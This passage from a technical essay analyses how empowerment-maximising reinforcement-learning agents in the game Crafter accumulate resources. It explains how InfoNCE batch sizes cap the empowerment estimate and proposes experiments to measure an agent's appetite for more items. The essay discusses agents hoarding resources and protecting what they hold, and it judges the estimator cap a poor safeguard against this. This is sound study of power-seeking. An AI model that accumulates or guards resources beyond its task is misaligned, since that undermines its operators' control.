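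An agent that counted only wood would therefore gather three pieces, be indifferent about the next three and avoid the last three. It can reach more stock levels from the middle of the range, just as it can reach more positions from the middle of a closed room than from a corner. This restraint appears only if the limit is within reach, and it weakens if the agent can turn a large pile of wood into other items that also count. It disappears when the horizon is long enough for the agent to go from an empty stock to a full one and back.

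### People in the same game

People playing Crafter also collect things, and researchers have asked whether empowerment helps to explain how players explore. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let adults and children aged 8 to 12 play a simplified version of the game for up to 20 minutes without a goal or a score. The analysis included 24 adults and 26 children, according to the earlier version of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025).

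For comparison, Lidayan and colleagues trained artificial agents for a million steps each, rewarding some for visiting varied states, some for finding new information and some for achievements, but none for empowerment. The adults had higher total empowerment than all the agents. Among both adults and children, those with higher empowerment also tended to unlock more achievements.

The program calculated one-step empowerment for each state from the player's own record of actions and results, then added up the values for all states to get the total. A state consisted of what the player was facing, the contents of the inventory, and any gain in health, food, water or energy. The program treated actions the player hadn't tried in a state as having unpredictable results.

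Every new combination of items creates a new state, and each state in which the player has learned what the actions do can add to the total. A player who has learned to control a hundred states can have twice the total of one who has learned to control fifty, whereas doubling the number of outcomes available from a single state adds only one bit. The 2025 version reports that this total rose steadily during play, while the variety of states visited rose quickly and then levelled off. The steady rise is consistent with empowerment saturating, because the logarithm applies within each state and not to the sum.

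The link with achievements is hard to interpret for the same reason. A player who collects and makes more things passes through more inventories, which can raise both scores whatever the player's motive. Randomly assigning people to games where extra items either do or don't open up new actions would better test whether they seek control.

Lidayan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Brändle and colleagues (2023) that comes closer to this. In a game about alchemy, adults tried to create elements that increased the number of reactions available to them, as an empowerment maximiser would. This is evidence about which kinds of things people acquire, but not about how many of one kind they would want.

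### Why the training signal levels off first

A trained agent learns from an estimate of its empowerment, never the true value. Many of these estimates have an upper limit that can be far lower than the limit the environment sets on true empowerment.

The simplest case is an agent with a fixed list of K skills. Skills then take the place of action sequences, so the action-side limit is log₂ K bits. With 64 skills, the empowerment estimate can't exceed 6 bits, even in a state from which the agent could reach a million distinguishable outcomes. Once each skill leads to a clearly different result, moving to a place with more options doesn't increase the agent's reward.

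The skill vectors in Ji and colleagues' method vary continuously, so there is no such list. Their classifier, however, learns with a method called InfoNCE, which works like an identity parade. The classifier sees what happened and must pick out the skill responsible from a batch of B candidates, one real and the rest drawn at random. If f(z) is its score for candidate z, the estimate is the average of

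log₂ [ 2^f(z) / ((1/B) Σ 2^f(zⱼ)) ]

where z is the real skill and the sum runs over all B candidates. (Programs normally use powers of e instead of 2, which only changes the units.) Because the real skill is one of the candidates, the sum is at least as large as 2^f(z), so the fraction can't exceed B and the estimate can't exceed log₂ B. Picking the right suspect out of 1,024 conveys at most 10 bits, however much more the evidence could have told.

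In Crafter, Ji and colleagues trained the classifier with batches of 4,096, which gives a cap of 12 bits. To calculate the reward for the skills, they compared each skill with 1,023 random ones, which gives a cap of 10 bits. The seeking policy's reward is an average of such values over time, so it can't exceed 10 bits either, apart from errors in the networks. Each item has a limit of nine, so complete control over just three of the 12 items would be worth 9.97 bits.

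The cap did not apply for the first 30% of training, because Ji and colleagues left out the part of the formula that compares the real skill with the other candidates. They then phased that part in, finishing at 1.6 billion steps. When they left the comparison out altogether, the agents unlocked more than nine achievements, but the reward was no longer an estimate of empowerment. The agents unlocked far fewer when the comparison was included from the start.

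We would expect this pattern if a capped signal weakened the incentive to try for more. Ji and colleagues attribute it instead to the comparison term discouraging exploration. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell them apart from the number of achievements. An agent trained with the comparison term may acquire less because it has little incentive to acquire more, or because it explores too little to discover what else it could acquire.

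### How general the limit is

One might hope to avoid the problem with a cleverer estimator. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that there is a limit for any method that comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a number that, with 99% probability, is no greater than the true mutual information, and suppose this holds for every possible distribution. If N is at least 50, then with at least 96% probability the number it returns is no more than

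2 ln N + 5 nats

A nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, so the limit is 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. A million samples can certify at most 47 bits. Certifying the empowerment of an agent with 1,000 switches would take more than 10¹⁴⁹ samples.

The proof works because a small sample can't rule out rare events. For any distribution with a lot of information, McAllester and Stratos construct another with much less that would usually produce samples of the same kind. A cautious method has to allow for the possibility that its samples came from the second distribution, so it can't report a high value for the first. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes from a closely related theorem that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the information.

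McAllester and Stratos also tested several estimators on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They used batches of 128 samples, which limits InfoNCE's estimate to 7 bits.

| True information (bits) | InfoNCE estimate (bits) | Difference of entropies (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

When the true information rose from 26.6 to 153.3 bits, the InfoNCE estimate hardly moved. The last column shows an alternative that McAllester and Stratos propose. It trains one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, and subtracts the second uncertainty from the first. This gives up the guarantee, since the result can be too high as well as too low, but it has no cap of this kind. (The figures are for a model of the right mathematical form, though a model of a slightly wrong form did about as well.)

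The theorem therefore limits what an estimator can guarantee, not what an agent can learn to pursue. Without InfoNCE, a designer could give an agent a reward that kept rising with its empowerment. The Gaussian method of Zhao and colleagues is not capped by batch size either, because it calculates capacity from a formula.

### What a cap does to the incentive

Consider an agent with N switches and enough time to set them all, so that its true empowerment is N bits. Assume that its skills produce all 2ᴺ patterns equally often and that its classifier is perfect. When the classifier sees a pattern, it rules out every candidate that would have produced a different one. Let M be the number of random candidates that would have produced the same pattern by chance. The classifier can't tell these from the real skill, so the estimate is

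log₂ B − average of log₂(1 + M)

With few switches, many candidates match, and the estimate is close to N. Once the patterns far outnumber the candidates, M is nearly always zero and the estimate stays at log₂ B.

| Switches (true empowerment in bits) | Estimate with 1,024 candidates | Estimate with 4,096 candidates | Estimate with 1,048,576 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
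| 10 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 |

With 1,024 candidates, going from 20 switches to 40 raises the reward by only about a thousandth of a bit, although it adds 20 bits of empowerment. Ordinary errors in a neural network would obscure a gain that small, and almost any drawback to acquiring the extra switches would outweigh it. To an observer, the agent would seem satisfied with 20 switches. It would still protect them, because losing most of them would lower the reward.

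Doubling the number of candidates raises the cap by one bit. How much more the agent then has an incentive to collect depends on the resource. Each switch adds one bit, so the agent has an incentive to collect one more switch. If the resource is identical coins that the agent can only count, a 10-bit cap starts to bind at around a thousand coins and an 11-bit cap at around two thousand.

The cap therefore takes effect earliest for configurable resources, which are the ones that true empowerment gives an agent the strongest reason to accumulate. An agent trained with 1,024 candidates might stop collecting switches after a dozen but still pick up its five-hundredth coin. It would stop at a dozen switches only because of the batch size, so its behaviour would not show that empowerment maximisers are easily satisfied with equipment.

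Removing the cap by brute force would take a lot of computation. Every comparison would need about a trillion candidates for the estimate to cover all 39.9 bits of the inventory with nine of each item. But designers have other reasons to want better estimates, and they can get them without that many candidates by using the difference of entropies. The cap is therefore a poor safeguard against hoarding, since it depends on a batch size chosen to fit on a computer chip.

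### Measuring the appetite for one more

The experiments so far have recorded staircases, a key, achievements and rising estimates of empowerment. None includes a plot of how readily an agent acquires another unit of a resource against how many units it already has. Such a plot would show directly whether the shrinking gain in empowerment from each extra unit makes the agent less likely to acquire more.

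Ji and colleagues have released their code, so it would take little work to record how much wood the seeking policy holds at each step and how often it picks up another piece. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because an agent with a lot of wood is usually further into the episode and may have run out of nearby trees. A better test would give the agent a randomly chosen stock at the start, place one more unit within reach and leave everything else the same.

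The agent must also give something up to get the unit. Making it wait would distort the results, because an agent with more empowerment loses more with each step it waits. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 and no empowerment while it waits would wait up to 13 steps for a second switch but only one step for an eleventh, although each switch adds exactly one bit. The experimenter can avoid this by subtracting a fixed penalty in bits from the agent's reward once. The agents would have to train with a range of such penalties and see the current one before they decide whether to take the unit. The experimenter would then find the highest penalty that an agent accepts at each level of stock.

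If the agent keeps the unit permanently and has time to use everything it holds, the formulas predict the following penalties at a discount factor of 0.95.

| Units already held | Coins, exact empowerment (bits) | Switches, exact empowerment (bits) | Switches, 1,024 candidates (bits) | Switches, 4,096 candidates (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 15.6 |
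| 100 | 0.28 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The experiment should use a world small enough that empowerment can be calculated exactly as well as estimated. It should vary the limit per item, the number of candidates and whether the inventory counts as part of the outcome. An agent that receives one point per item would serve as the linear comparison, and it should accept the same penalty at every level of stock until it reaches the limit.

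These variations would distinguish the possible causes of restraint. If the logarithm is responsible, the penalty the agent accepts should fall gradually as coins accumulate, and changing the number of candidates should make little difference while the estimate is well below its cap. If the limit per item is responsible, raising that limit should delay the fall. If the estimator is responsible, an agent with switches should start seeking more of them once it is retrained with a larger batch.
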